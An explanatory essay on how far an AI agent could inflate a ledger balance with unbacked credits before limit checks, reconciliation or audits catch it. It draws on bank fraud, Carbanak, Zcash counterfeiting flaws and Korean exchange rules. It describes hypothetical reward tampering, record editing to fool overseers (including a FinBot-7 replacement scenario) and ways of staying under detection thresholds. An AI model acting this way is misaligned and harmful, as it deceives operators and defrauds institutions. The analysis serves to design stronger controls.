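# Fabricated Account Balances: How Large Can They Grow Before They Are Detected?

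## Unbacked balances and the limits that hold thieves back

A fabricated account balance is a sum that appears in a financial ledger although nobody paid it in. Dishonest employees and hackers have long created such balances, usually to steal real money or hide a loss. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, could create them for a different reason. If an operator told an agent to make an account balance as high as possible and gave it write access to the ledger, entering a false credit would take far less work than earning the money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (Marino, 2025) describes a similar case, in which an operator instructs an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. That agent would have to acquire coins on a blockchain it cannot rewrite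 alone, while an agent working in a company's own ledger may face no such obstacle.

Most ledgers have some mixture of limits, comparisons and monitoring, but part of the protection against theft comes from the difficulty of getting away with the money. That part doesn't stop an agent that pursues only the recorded number, because the agent has no reason to take the money out.

### What a bank balance is

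An account's balance is the running sum of the ledger entries that raise or lower it. In a bank's ledger, the balance of a deposit account is the amount the bank owes the customer. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), an introduction by Bank of England economists, describes a deposit as an IOU from the bank to its customer. When the customer pays a shop by debit card, the banking sector owes the customer less and the shop more. One party's financial asset is always another party's debt, so a customer's savings are a liability in the bank's own accounts.

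A bank can therefore raise a balance by recording that it owes more, and it does so whenever it lends. In a companion article, *Money creation in the modern economy* (2014), the same economists explain that when a bank makes a loan, it credits the borrower's account with a deposit of the same size, and that this deposit is new money. The Bank of England's *How is money created?*, a page for the general public, gives the example of a £100 loan. The borrower has £100 more in the account and owes £100 more, so the bank has created money without creating wealth. Nobody paid that £100 in, but it is backed by the borrower's promise to repay, which the bank records as an asset.

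An *unbacked balance* is an account balance with no matching asset or genuine payment behind it. Suppose an agent credits an account with £100 without a loan, deposit or incoming transfer. The bank now appears to owe the account holder £100 but has received nothing. On the account holder's screen, this £100 looks exactly like a borrowed £100. The difference lies elsewhere in the books or outside them, so checking the account alone cannot reveal it.

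### Why stolen money is hard to keep

A high balance on a screen is worth little to a thief. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley base their explanation on Regulation E of the US Federal Reserve, which limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers to $50. Most banks refund the whole loss. If a customer could easily make untraceable and irreversible transfers online, she could move her savings to another account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund, doubling her money. Banks could not then offer the guarantee. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password. For irreversible payments, such as a cashier's cheque or a Western Union transfer, the customer has to appear in person with identification and sign.

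This leaves the password thief in an odd position: "They can see the money, they just can't get it out". The usual way round is a money mule, a person who receives the stolen transfer into an ordinary account and forwards it, less a commission, through a channel that nobody can reverse. Thieves often recruit mules with offers of work from home, and many mules believe that the job is real. Florêncio and Herley work through a theft of $9,000 with a 10% commission:

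| | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

Once the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and takes it back from the mule. The mule has already sent $8,100 away, so the thief has in effect stolen that amount from the mule. If the mule cannot pay, a bank is left with a debt it may never collect.

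Mules are scarce and don't last long. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handle a single transfer of a little under $10,000. Stolen passwords are much more plentiful. Torpig, a network of infected computers, collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. An industry report that Florêncio and Herley cite put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, a companion paper of 2010, Florêncio and Herley conclude that a small fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud at all, since thieves already hold more accounts than they can drain. The *cash-out bottleneck* is the difficulty of turning a stolen or false balance into money that cannot be clawed back.

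The evidence that mules are the bottleneck is uneven. The best support is a set of five thefts from small organisations that Krebs documented, in which thieves took about $5.0 million and banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of it. But a reporter chose which cases to write up, and the thieves still kept about a fifth of the money. The low price of stolen credentials is weaker support. Sellers offered accounts with a face value of $10 million for $500, but Florêncio and Herley concede that nobody had observed a sale. In earlier work they had attributed the low prices to cheating among the criminals, which would not require a shortage of mules. They also confine their argument to US consumer accounts, and they wrote before cryptocurrency came into wide use as another irreversible channel. The same mechanism applies in other settings where a bank can reverse transfers, because the thief's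 gain still depends on moving the money out in a way the bank cannot reverse.

Florêncio and Herley also ask whether a thief could escape notice by taking small sums. To steal $10,000 in 1,000 transfers, with a better than even chance that nobody notices any of them, the thief needs (1 − *p*)^1000 > 0.5, where *p* is the chance that a single transfer is noticed. That requires *p* to be below 0.07%, and they judge that large transfers would work better for the thief. The calculation assumes that every transfer has the same independent chance of being noticed. It also assumes that the victims are the ones checking, and they have good reason to read their statements because they have lost money.

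### An agent that needs only the number

A *balance maximiser* is an agent whose goal is a higher recorded balance, whether or not the money can be spent. The cash-out bottleneck may not constrain such an agent. A thief needs a transfer that survives discovery of the fraud, which is why it is worth paying a mule a commission. Even the Carbanak gang, which wrote false balances into banks' own systems, still had to move cash out afterwards. For a balance maximiser, a credit counts for as long as it stays in the ledger, and it can stay there without a mule, a second bank or a Western Union transfer.

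When a thief steals $9,000, a customer is left $9,000 short, and that customer's complaint starts the reversal. The agent's unbacked credit takes nothing out of any customer's account, so nobody has cause to complain, at least until the institution cannot pay what its ledger shows. Discovery therefore depends almost entirely on the institution's own controls.

The agent still loses when an accountant strikes out the false entry, because its balance drops, but this happens only after discovery. The bottleneck of getting money out of the account would also return if the operator measured success by withdrawals to an outside bank, or if the agent had to spend from the account to keep running. Without such arrangements, detection is the main remaining constraint.

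AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have terms for this behaviour. The terms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of obtaining reward that the designer did not intend. An agent *games* a reward process when it exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with the process. It *tampers* with the process when it improperly influences it, either by altering the function that computes the reward or by corrupting the information that the function receives.

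An agent scored on the balance of one account could raise its score by $1 million by borrowing that amount and leaving it in the account. This is gaming, because the ledger is accurate but the operator is no richer. The agent could get the same increase by recording a $1 million credit with nothing behind it, which is tampering because it makes the ledger wrong. Controls that look for missing assets can help only against the false credit, since the borrowed money is real.

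A false credit is a form of what Everitt and colleagues call input tampering. Their reward function receives an observation *O* = *O*(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the true state of the world and Θ determines how the observation represents that state. The agent tampers when it pushes Θ outside its intended range. Their examples include a self-driving car that exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and then stops driving. They do not discuss ledgers, but the same idea applies. If *A* is the money received and *B* is the recorded balance, an accurate ledger keeps *B* = *A*. False credits totalling *F* make it *B* = *A* + *F*, and an agent rewarded for *B* gains as much from a dollar of *F* as from a dollar of *A*.

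In one of the toy worlds from Everitt and colleagues, *F* has a ceiling. An agent rewarded for visible diamonds can stick up to four fake ones onto its field of view, but trying to add a fifth wipes out all of them. A ledger has no such ceiling unless somebody builds one. The researchers look for remedies in the agent's design, for instance by basing reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, so that it gains nothing by faking an observation. Ledger controls matter where nobody has managed to build the agent that way.

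Other researchers draw the line between gaming and tampering less firmly, and even Everitt and colleagues class input tampering as a special kind of gaming. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which studies language models that manipulate users into giving good ratings, uses the term "gaming" but acknowledges that "tampering" would also fit the mathematics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, and calls that boundary fuzzy as well. False credits are an easier case than most, because accounting rules state the intended relationship, which is that every credit should correspond to a payment or an asset. They would fall mainly into the second category in *AI Finds A Way*, poorly constrained environments, for which the usual remedy is to enforce constraints that the designers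 had left implicit.

### Detection as a substitute limit

The difficulty of cashing out limits a thief's gain. If it does not restrain a balance maximiser, the need to stay undetected might limit the false total in much the same way. This is an inference from combining the arguments of Florêncio and Herley with those of Everitt and colleagues, neither of whom makes the claim. Its worth depends on what the controls can detect.

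The simplest control is a *limit check*, a rule that blocks or flags a balance or entry above a fixed amount. *Reconciliation* compares the ledger with an independent record of what is held, such as a statement from another bank. The two records rarely match to the cent because a payment in transit appears in one before the other. Staff therefore set a *reconciliation tolerance* and don't investigate differences below it.

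Checking a reported balance against underlying records is much less reliable if whoever reports the balance can also change those records. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a study of how language models behave under threat of replacement, includes a scenario in which a finance agent called FinBot-7 reports a company's annual profit to a board that will replace the agent after consecutive losses. The board checks the report against the raw revenue and expense figures, but the agent can also edit those figures. If it altered them to match its report, the board would find no discrepancy.

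*Anomaly detection* flags entries or patterns that are unlikely given the ledger's normal activity. It is usually a *flow check*, which examines individual entries or how fast balances change. A reconciliation of all balances is a *level check*, which examines a total at one moment. An institution needs both because entries that look normal can pass every flow check and still add up to a total that fails a level check. Any of these controls may act only after a *detection lag*, the time between a false entry and its discovery. In ordinary bank theft, Florêncio and Herley reckon that weeks or months may pass before victims notice missing funds.

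The *stealth limit* is the largest unbacked total an agent can keep undetected for a stated time. The definition includes a time because an agent may be able to hide a far larger total until tonight's reconciliation than for a year.

The claim could fail even if every control works as its designers intended. The stealth limit may be high enough to hide a total that the institution would consider disastrous. Or the agent may not mind detection, for instance because its objective counts the highest balance ever reached, which a later correction would not reduce. The claim also assumes that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists an incentive to cheat when unsupervised and to disable monitoring systems among the known problems of agent design.

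A hypothetical payments company owes its customers $10 billion across one million accounts, an average of $10,000 each. It caps each account at $5 million. Once a day it compares the sum of all balances with the records of the outside banks that hold the customers' money, and it investigates only if the difference exceeds $1 million. That tolerance is 0.01% of the total, or one dollar per account, which an accountant might well consider strict. By Krebs's figure of a little under $10,000 per mule, a thief would need more than a hundred mules to move the same $1 million out.

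## Tracing a fabricated credit through the books

Companies and banks keep their books by double entry, which records every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. In a bank's books, a debit increases an asset or reduces a debt, and a credit does the reverse. When a customer receives $1,000 from outside the bank, the bank debits the account that holds its own money, because it has $1,000 more, and credits the customer's account, because it owes the customer $1,000 more. If every entry follows this rule, the bank's assets always equal its debts plus its capital, the amount that would be left for the owners after the bank paid those debts.

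In this example, a small bank keeps $10,000 at a larger one. It owes $1,000 to the account that an agent is trying to maximise and $8,000 to other customers, which leaves $1,000 of capital. The agent then adds $1,000 to that account's balance. The table shows the resulting books, depending on what else the agent changes.

| What the agent does | Recorded assets | Assets on the larger bank's statement | Agent's account | Other customers | Capital |
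|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Adds a credit and no debit | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Adds a credit and a false asset | $11,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Adds a credit and debits another customer | $10,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 | $1,000 |
| Changes only the figure it reads | $10,000 | $10,000 | $1,000, displayed as $2,000 | $8,000 | $1,000 |

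### Where the debit goes

If the agent enters no debit, debts and capital come to $11,000 against assets of $10,000. Accounting staff would find this with a trial balance, a list of all accounts in which total debits must equal total credits. Many banks keep customer accounts in a separate detailed ledger and carry only their total into the main one. Staff at those banks would find the gap when they compared the two ledgers. Accounting software usually rejects one-sided entries, but it doesn't check entries that bypass it. A trial balance needs no information from outside the bank, and its totals should match exactly, so a one-sided entry of $1,000 would make it fail just as one of $1 billion would.

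The books do balance if the agent also records that the larger bank holds another $1,000. Nothing in the ledger then contradicts the credit, so it has to be checked against outside records. Reconciliation staff would see that the larger bank's statement still shows $10,000, and an external auditor could confirm the figure by writing to that bank directly. The statement must reach them without passing through the agent, because the agent could otherwise change both records being compared, as FinBot-7 could with its company's revenue figures.

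However, reconciling the bank statement would not catch every false debit. If the agent recorded the $1,000 as an expense, the owners' capital would fall to zero, but recorded assets would stay at $10,000, matching the statement. To catch the false expense, the person who approves spending would have to notice that no invoice supports it.

Debiting another customer is theft, even if the agent never withdraws the money. The bank still owes its customers $9,000 in total and still has the assets to pay them, so the trial balance and the reconciliation both pass. The customer who lost $1,000 is the person most likely to notice, on reading a statement, and the bank can then look up who authorised the transfer. Debiting customers also limits the agent's gain to the $8,000 in the other customers' accounts, unless the bank allows overdrafts, whereas recording a false asset has no such limit.

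The agent could also leave the ledger alone and alter the figure it receives from it, for instance by changing the program that reports the balance. Accountants, auditors and customers would find nothing wrong, because the ledger is correct and the bank owes nobody any extra money. The engineers who run the agent can check for this by reading the balance from the ledger over a separate connection and comparing it with the figure the agent received. Altering that figure gains the agent nothing if the operator calculates its score from the separate reading, but if the score depends on the altered figure, no ledger control limits how large that figure can grow.

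### How the Carbanak gang hid inflated balances

From late 2013 a criminal gang broke into the networks of banks, mostly in Russia, using malware that the security company Kaspersky named Carbanak. Kaspersky's *Carbanak APT* (2015) describes how the attackers recorded video of employees' screens, learned each bank's routines and then impersonated staff who had permission to move money. According to Europol's *A global threat to financial institutions*, the gang stole by transferring money to its own accounts, commanding cash machines to dispense notes, and raising account balances so that mules could withdraw the difference.

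In an alert to banks and retailers, Visa gave the example of attackers who raised an account's balance from $1,000 to $10,000 and then transferred $9,000 out, so that the account holder would see nothing unusual. IBM also said the fraud was hard to see because the accounts showed their true balances again once the money had left. A Kaspersky investigator told the *New York Times*, according to PYMNTS, that many banks checked their accounts only about every ten hours, which left time to change a balance and move the money.

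The round numbers are probably an illustration rather than a record of a particular theft. In its report, Kaspersky mentions only that the attackers updated account holders' balances, and the other reports appear to rely on its investigation.

None of them describes the other side of the $9,000 credit. Under double-entry bookkeeping, though, the withdrawal cannot have closed the gap that the credit opened. The credit made the bank's records overstate its debt to the customer by $9,000. Once the gang withdrew the money, the customer's balance was right again, but the bank had $9,000 less cash, so it was still short by the same amount. The withdrawal removed the discrepancy from an account whose owner reads the statements and left it in the bank's own books, where only the bank's staff or auditors could find it.

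Kaspersky observed that the gang appeared to limit its takings to about $10 million per victim, and guessed at two possible reasons. Mules may have been unable to move more than that, which would be the cash-out bottleneck. Or the gang may have stayed within the amount that banks budget for fraud to avoid a full investigation, which would be close to a stealth limit. PYMNTS reported the $10 million as a limit per transaction and added that the gang hit some banks several times, in which case a single bank could have lost more. Kaspersky also warned on Securelist, its research site, that nothing about the break-in itself capped what an infected bank could lose.

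### An unspent balance stays exposed

If the Carbanak gang had only wanted to maximise the balance, it would have stopped at $10,000 and needed no money mules. But the extra $9,000 would have stayed in the account, where the customer could see it on the next statement and the bank could find it at the next limit check, reconciliation or audit.

A thief needs the false balance to last only until the transfer goes through. Kaspersky estimated that the gang spent two to four months inside each bank, and Krebs on Security (2015) cited a separate investigation by the security firms Fox-IT and Group-IB that found an average of 42 days between the break-in and the theft. But the inflated balance could be gone within hours. A balance maximiser, by contrast, has to get past every check for as long as it wants the credit to count.

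Suppose a bank checks its accounts once a day, and each check has an independent 5% chance of finding a particular false credit. A thief who faces only one check escapes detection 95% of the time. An agent that keeps the credit for 30 days escapes with probability 0.95^30, or about 21%, and one that keeps it for a year has practically no chance of escaping.

Assuming that the checks are independent probably overstates the chance of detection. If Monday's check misses an entry because it doesn't cover that type of account, Tuesday's check will miss it for the same reason, and a year of identical checks may find little more than the first. The agent's risk of being caught grows over time mainly when the checks differ, for example when an auditor picks a new sample or compares the ledger with a record that the daily checks don't use.

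The agent avoids the risks of withdrawing money. Kaspersky came across the gang in the spring of 2014, while investigating cash machines that had dispensed notes to people who had not touched them. Moving money out had attracted attention before anyone noticed a false balance. Kaspersky also observed that banks' fraud detection concentrated on transactions in customer accounts. If an agent leaves its balance alone, such systems have only the original credit to examine. Leaving the money in place therefore removes one limit on the agent but keeps the false balance open to discovery, which matters only if somebody examines balances that are not moving.

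### Zcash and checks that operate only at the exit

Users of the cryptocurrency Zcash can keep coins in *shielded pools*, where the sender, recipient and amount of each payment are secret. The network verifies a payment inside a pool with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the payment obeys the rules without revealing its details. Because the amounts are secret, nobody can add up the coins inside a pool the way an accountant adds up customer balances.

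However, movements into and out of a pool are public. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*, a help page from one of the currency's developers, explains that the network keeps a running tally for each pool and never lets a pool release more coins than have entered it. This rule is called the turnstile.

In February 2019 the company that created Zcash disclosed a flaw in Sprout, the oldest pool. The procedure for setting up the proof system had produced some extra values by mistake (Electric Coin Company, 2019). Anyone who had those values could construct a valid-looking proof of a false statement, and so create unlimited coins inside the pool. The values were not in the Zcash software, but they were in a transcript of the setup that the company had posted online. Ariel Gabizon, one of the company's cryptographers, discovered the flaw on 1 March 2018, about a year and a half after Zcash's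 launch. The company deleted the transcript and pretended the deletion was an accident. Only four people knew of the flaw until an upgrade removed it in October 2018.

Electric Coin Company believed that nobody had exploited the flaw. It argued that few people had the necessary skill, and it searched the blockchain for a trace that an attack might have left but found none. It also reasoned that there was no sign of counterfeiting as long as the public tally for Sprout stayed above zero.

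The tally is a weak test for counterfeit coins that stay in the pool. If *D* coins have entered the pool and *W* have left, the tally is *D* − *W*. Creating *F* counterfeit coins in the pool raises the holders' total balance to *D* − *W* + *F* but does not change the tally. Suppose 1,000 genuine coins have entered and a counterfeiter creates a million counterfeit ones. If the counterfeiter never withdraws any, the tally stays at 1,000. If the counterfeiter withdraws 300, the tally drops to 700, as it would after a withdrawal of genuine coins. The loss emerges only when the owners of the genuine coins try to withdraw all 1,000 and the turnstile stops them after 700.

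The turnstile limits a counterfeiter's withdrawals to the number of genuine coins in the pool, but it doesn't limit the number of false coins inside. A balance maximiser that never withdrew would not trigger it, however large its balance grew. The search for a footprint did not depend on withdrawals, so it could in principle have caught such an agent, but the company said only that an attack "might" leave a footprint. An ordinary company can detect false balances more easily because its staff can add up the balances in its ledger. It would have the same weakness as Zcash if its staff verified a balance only when the owner asked to withdraw it.

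Zcash's developers faced the problem again in 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that on 29 May Hornby, with the help of Anthropic's AI model Opus 4.8, found a counterfeiting flaw in Orchard, a newer shielded pool. The flaw had existed since the pool opened in May 2022. Hornby's exploit created unlimited, undetectable counterfeit coins on a private test network. Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026) put the pool's holdings at more than 4.5 million coins. Developers repaired the flaw within days. Wilcox and colleagues consider earlier exploitation unlikely, but they acknowledge that cryptography alone cannot show whether it happened and that users should not have to rely on their opinion.

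The developers decided to address the flaw by opening a new pool, Ironwood, and counting the coins as they left Orchard. Under the design in the Zcash documentation, holders can withdraw coins from Orchard or split their holdings there, but nobody can put new value in. BSC News reported the developers' argument that anyone with counterfeit coins would have a strong incentive to move them before the migration ended. If nobody tried to withdraw excess coins, that would be strong evidence that nobody had exploited the flaw.

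This is reasonable if the counterfeiter is a thief. A balance maximiser has no reason to withdraw the counterfeit coins, so every genuine coin could leave Orchard without anyone trying to withdraw a counterfeit one. The tally would then reach zero with the counterfeit coins still inside.

The test takes time because nobody, including a thief, has to move their coins. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* explains that coins stay in Orchard until their owner transfers them. About 11% of the Orchard balance moved in the first two days, according to the investment firm Galaxy, which pointed out that any shortfall would fall on whoever left last. That gave honest holders a reason to hurry, though they also had a reason to wait, since a pool with few users offers less privacy.

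An upgrade on 5 November 2026 ended the exit test for Sprout by abolishing the only transaction format that the pool could use. The Block's *Zcash's major network upgrade NU7 goes live on mainnet* (2026) reported that about 12,224 coins were still inside, worth some $15 million at the price it quoted. Nobody can withdraw them now, so the tally will never fall to zero and the test can never reveal a counterfeit coin that stayed in the pool. A thief who had left counterfeit coins there could no longer sell them, but a balance maximiser would have lost nothing unless its operator stopped counting unspendable coins.

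## Reading the maximum from balance limits and reconciliation tolerances

Zcash's turnstile stops withdrawals at an exact number of coins, which anyone can work out in advance. Limit checks and reconciliations in an ordinary ledger also follow fixed rules, so whoever checks the ledger can calculate the largest unbacked total that would pass them. That maximum holds only if the agent cannot change the thresholds or the records that staff compare, and other controls may catch a smaller total.

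The hypothetical payments company described earlier owes $10 billion to one million accounts, caps each account at $5 million, and reconciles once a day with a tolerance of $1 million.

### Caps per account and caps on the total

If the operator scores the agent on a single account that holds $10,000 of genuine money, the agent can add at most $4.99 million before it reaches the cap. This maximum holds if the software blocks any entry that would exceed the cap. If the software only flags such entries, the maximum depends on whether someone acts on the flag.

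Even with a cap on each account, the total can grow with the number of accounts. If the agent can write to *n* accounts and its score counts all of them, it can add at most *nC* − *B*, where *C* is the cap and *B* is the genuine money already in those accounts. That is just under $50 million for ten accounts and $4.99 trillion for all one million, or 499 times what the company really owes.

The cap is so high because it has to cover the company's largest customer, while the average customer has $10,000. If the company capped ordinary accounts at $50,000 and gave higher caps only to named large customers, an agent with one average account could add $40,000 instead of $4.99 million. The company would also have to restrict the agent's permission to open new accounts or move its account into the higher tier, since either would let it get around the lower cap. Limiting the size of each entry isn't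 enough by itself either, because a hundred entries of $10,000 add up to $1 million.

An aggregate cap limits the sum of several balances. If the company allows no more than $5 million across all the accounts that the agent can write to, the agent gains nothing by spreading its credits among them. The company has to know which accounts those are, and the list of the agent's permissions is a better guide than the names on the accounts.

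The company could instead cap the whole ledger, which doesn't require knowing who controls which accounts. But the cap must leave room for genuine deposits. If the company sets it at $10.5 billion to allow for growth, false credits can use up the spare $500 million. The company can avoid this by tying the cap to verified money, so that the software rejects any credit that would raise the total above what the outside banks report. This in effect reconciles the ledger before each entry, though it still needs some tolerance for payments in transit.

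### Tolerance, interval and what happens to small differences

The largest fabricated balance that can go undetected under a reconciliation depends on the tolerance, the interval between checks, and what staff do with differences too small to investigate. A company may have a written policy on the first two but leave the handling of small differences to habit, even though it can change the maximum by a factor of hundreds.

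Suppose the agent adds $1 million in false credits on the first day. The ledger shows $10.001 billion and the outside banks report $10 billion. The difference is within the tolerance, so nobody investigates. If staff carry the difference forward, the next day's comparison includes it, and one more dollar of false credit would trigger an investigation. The hidden total therefore can never pass $1 million, however many days go by.

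Staff may instead clear the difference by recording an adjustment, so that the next day's comparison starts from zero. This is sensible for bank fees and rounding errors that would cost more to trace than they are worth. But the false credit stays in the agent's account, and another $1 million can pass the next day. With a tolerance *T*, the hidden total can reach *kT* after *k* checks. Over 250 working days, it could grow to $250 million, or 2.5% of what the company owes.

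The agent would need 50 accounts at the $5 million cap to hold that much, ignoring the genuine money in them. If it controlled only one account, the cap would stop it on the fifth day. The combined maximum is therefore the smaller of the room left under the caps and the amount that can pass reconciliation.

Some companies might clear the difference by paying $1 million of their own into the customers' bank account. The company's money would then back the false credit, but the agent's balance would be just as high. Whichever method staff use, they can restore the $1 million maximum by keeping a running total of everything they have cleared without evidence and applying the tolerance to that total. They would have to investigate more often, because unexplained fees and rounding errors also accumulate in the total until somebody documents them.

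Checking more often would not necessarily solve the company's problem. The table applies the same $1 million tolerance whether the company checks every 24 hours or every five minutes, which is 288 times a day, and it leaves out the account caps.

| Interval | Small differences | Maximum after 1 day | Maximum after 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Carried forward | $1 million | $1 million |
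| 24 hours | Cleared | $1 million | $250 million |
| 5 minutes | Carried forward | $1 million | $1 million |
| 5 minutes | Cleared | $288 million | $72 billion |

More frequent checks do not change the maximum if staff carry differences forward, but they raise it greatly if staff clear them. A company that switches to five-minute checks and keeps clearing differences would have to cut its tolerance to about $3,500 per check to keep the maximum at $1 million a day. Shorter intervals do limit how long a total can stay above the tolerance. Between checks, only the caps limit the total.

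These figures assume that the two records would match exactly if there were no false credits. In practice, payments in transit make the difference between them vary. If *d* is the genuine difference on a given day and *F* is the false total, the check passes when *F* + *d* lies between −*T* and *T*. Suppose *d* varies between −$600,000 and +$600,000. Then $1.6 million in false credits would pass on the most favourable day for the agent, but anything above $400,000 would trigger an investigation on the least favourable day. A false total that has to pass on both days cannot exceed $400,000, so when staff carry differences forward, the stealth limit over a long period can be well below the tolerance.

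Like a cap on single accounts, the tolerance can add up across accounts. If the company kept its customers' money at 20 banks and allowed a $1 million difference at each, differences totaling up to $20 million could pass unless staff also applied a tolerance to the sum.

### Audit materiality

External auditors examine a company's accounts once a year, and they don't try to find every error. Under international auditing standards, a misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. When auditors plan their work, they set materiality as an amount, often about 5% of pre-tax profit. They design their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality, because several smaller errors may together be material. They also set a much lower threshold, often around 5% of materiality, and don't report errors below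 it to the company's directors unless they have another reason to.

Materiality is usually a percentage of profit, so it grows with the institution. By these rules of thumb, the auditors of a bank that earns £200 million would set materiality at £10 million and report errors above £500,000. At a bank that earns £6 billion, the figures would be £300 million and £15 million. The higher threshold makes sense because a £10 million error would hardly change an investor's view of the larger bank, but a false credit of that size is no harder to enter in its ledger. UK auditing standards require the auditor of a listed company to publish the materiality figure in the audit report, so anyone can look it up.

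Materiality shows how large an error an audit aims to catch, so a bank that wants protection against a false credit of £100 million cannot rely on an audit planned around £300 million. It does not mark the size at which a false credit will be detected. Auditors may find one of £1 million because they happened to test that account, and they may miss one of £400 million if somebody has forged the supporting records.

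If the payments company earned $100 million before tax, the 5% rule would put materiality at $5 million. When staff carry differences forward, up to $1 million can go undetected, which is well below materiality, so the audit adds little to the daily check. But up to $250 million, or 50 times materiality, can build up when staff clear differences. Auditors would have good reason to add up a year's cleared differences, which no single daily check does.

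In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted a 5% threshold as a first step in assessing materiality, but rejected the habit of treating any misstatement below it as immaterial. They expected companies and auditors to consider the circumstances as well as the size. A small misstatement may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, conceals an unlawful transaction or increases managers' pay. The SEC staff also warned that a deliberate misstatement can be unlawful even when it is immaterial, because US law requires listed companies to keep accurate books and records.

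The SEC staff wrote the bulletin with managers who adjust earnings in mind, and it does not cover software that makes false entries for its own ends. But an agent scored on a balance is in much the same position as a manager whose bonus depends on the figure he reports. And if managers discover the agent's false credit and leave it in place because it is small, they too are acting deliberately. The bulletin matters mainly after discovery, since it gives auditors no new way to find a small false credit. It suggests that a tolerance is suitable only for innocent differences. Once employees have reason to think somebody fabricated an entry, they should investigate it whatever its size, because whoever made it may be able to make others.

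A later bulletin, No. 108 (2006), addresses errors that build up over several years. In the SEC staff's example, a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. The error changes the latest year's profit by only $20, but the balance sheet is wrong by $100. Companies that looked only at the yearly effect could let such an error grow indefinitely, so the SEC staff told them to measure it both ways. A customer's balance is also a liability, and a company that clears small differences every day can similarly miss an error that builds up over many days.

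### Five-minute checks in South Korea

South Korea's regulators examined reconciliation at the country's five main cryptocurrency exchanges in early 2026, after one of them, Bithumb, mistakenly paid customers a promotional reward in bitcoin instead of won. An exchange reconciles by comparing the coins recorded in its internal ledger with the coins in its wallets. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) gives the findings announced on 6 April. Three of the five exchanges reconciled every 24 hours, too slowly to respond in time to a mistaken payout. The exchanges were also poorly prepared to halt transactions when they found a large gap between ledger and wallets.

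The Commission required all five exchanges to reconcile every five minutes and to install an automatic halt for large mismatches. Accounting firms must verify the exchanges' holdings monthly instead of quarterly, and the exchanges must disclose the quantity of each coin in their ledgers and wallets.

All five have since adopted the shorter interval, according to the newspaper report *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소* (임, 2026), which is based on data that the Financial Supervisory Service gave to a member of parliament.

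| Exchange | Interval at the inspection | Interval by October 2026 | Start of current system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | November 2022 |
| DigitalX (formerly Korbit) | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 March 2026 |
| Bithumb | 24 hours | 2 minutes | May 2026 |
| Coinone | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 1 June 2026 |
| Gopax | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 26 August 2026 |

The Commission wanted the systems ready by May, so Gopax was almost three months late. It is less clear whether the automatic halt is working. 임 reports that supervisors visited Bithumb in July and found that it now checks continuously for balance differences, but does not report that Bithumb or any other exchange halts transactions automatically.

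The five-minute interval alone does not determine a maximum either. It limits how long a large mismatch can go unnoticed, but the size of mismatch that triggers a halt depends on separate criteria, which the Commission said would follow. 아시아투데이's *금융당국, 가상자산 거래소 내부통제 뜯어고친다…5분 단위 점검 의무화* describes a halt above "a certain level" of mismatch without giving an amount. The maximum also depends on how each exchange handles smaller differences, as explained above.

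The inspectors found that all five exchanges held at least as much cryptocurrency as their books showed, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. But a surplus can hide false credits. If an exchange owes its customers 1,000 coins and holds 1,030, checking only that the holdings cover the balances would miss 30 false coins, even with no tolerance for discrepancies. Staff can prevent this by recording the exchange's own coins separately and checking the rest against customers' balances for surpluses as well as shortfalls.

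An automatic halt on withdrawals alone would stop a thief who had not yet moved the coins, but it would leave a balance maximiser's false balance in place. To limit the total, the halt must also block new credits to accounts, and staff must correct the ledger before lifting the halt.

The regulators also wanted limits on single entries. 아시아투데이 reports that four of the five exchanges had no automatic check of a payout's recipient and amount, and let a single employee or department head approve payouts. The Commission plans to require software that blocks a payout if its unit or quantity differs from what the exchange had planned. That check could stop a false credit of any size, provided that the agent could not also edit the exchange's record of the planned payout.

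In June the exchanges' trade association followed with a code of practice, which took effect on the 30th. 동아일보's *거래소 위험관리 모범규준 발표 ‘빗썸 오지급 사태 재발 방지’* (2026) reports that exchanges must set limits in advance for high-risk transactions and stop any entry that exceeds them. One person must enter each such transaction, another must approve it, and an independent third party must cross-check it. But the code defines high-risk transactions as those in which staff intervene manually. An exchange might therefore treat entries that an AI agent makes through software as automated and exempt them from the limits, even though nobody had reviewed them.

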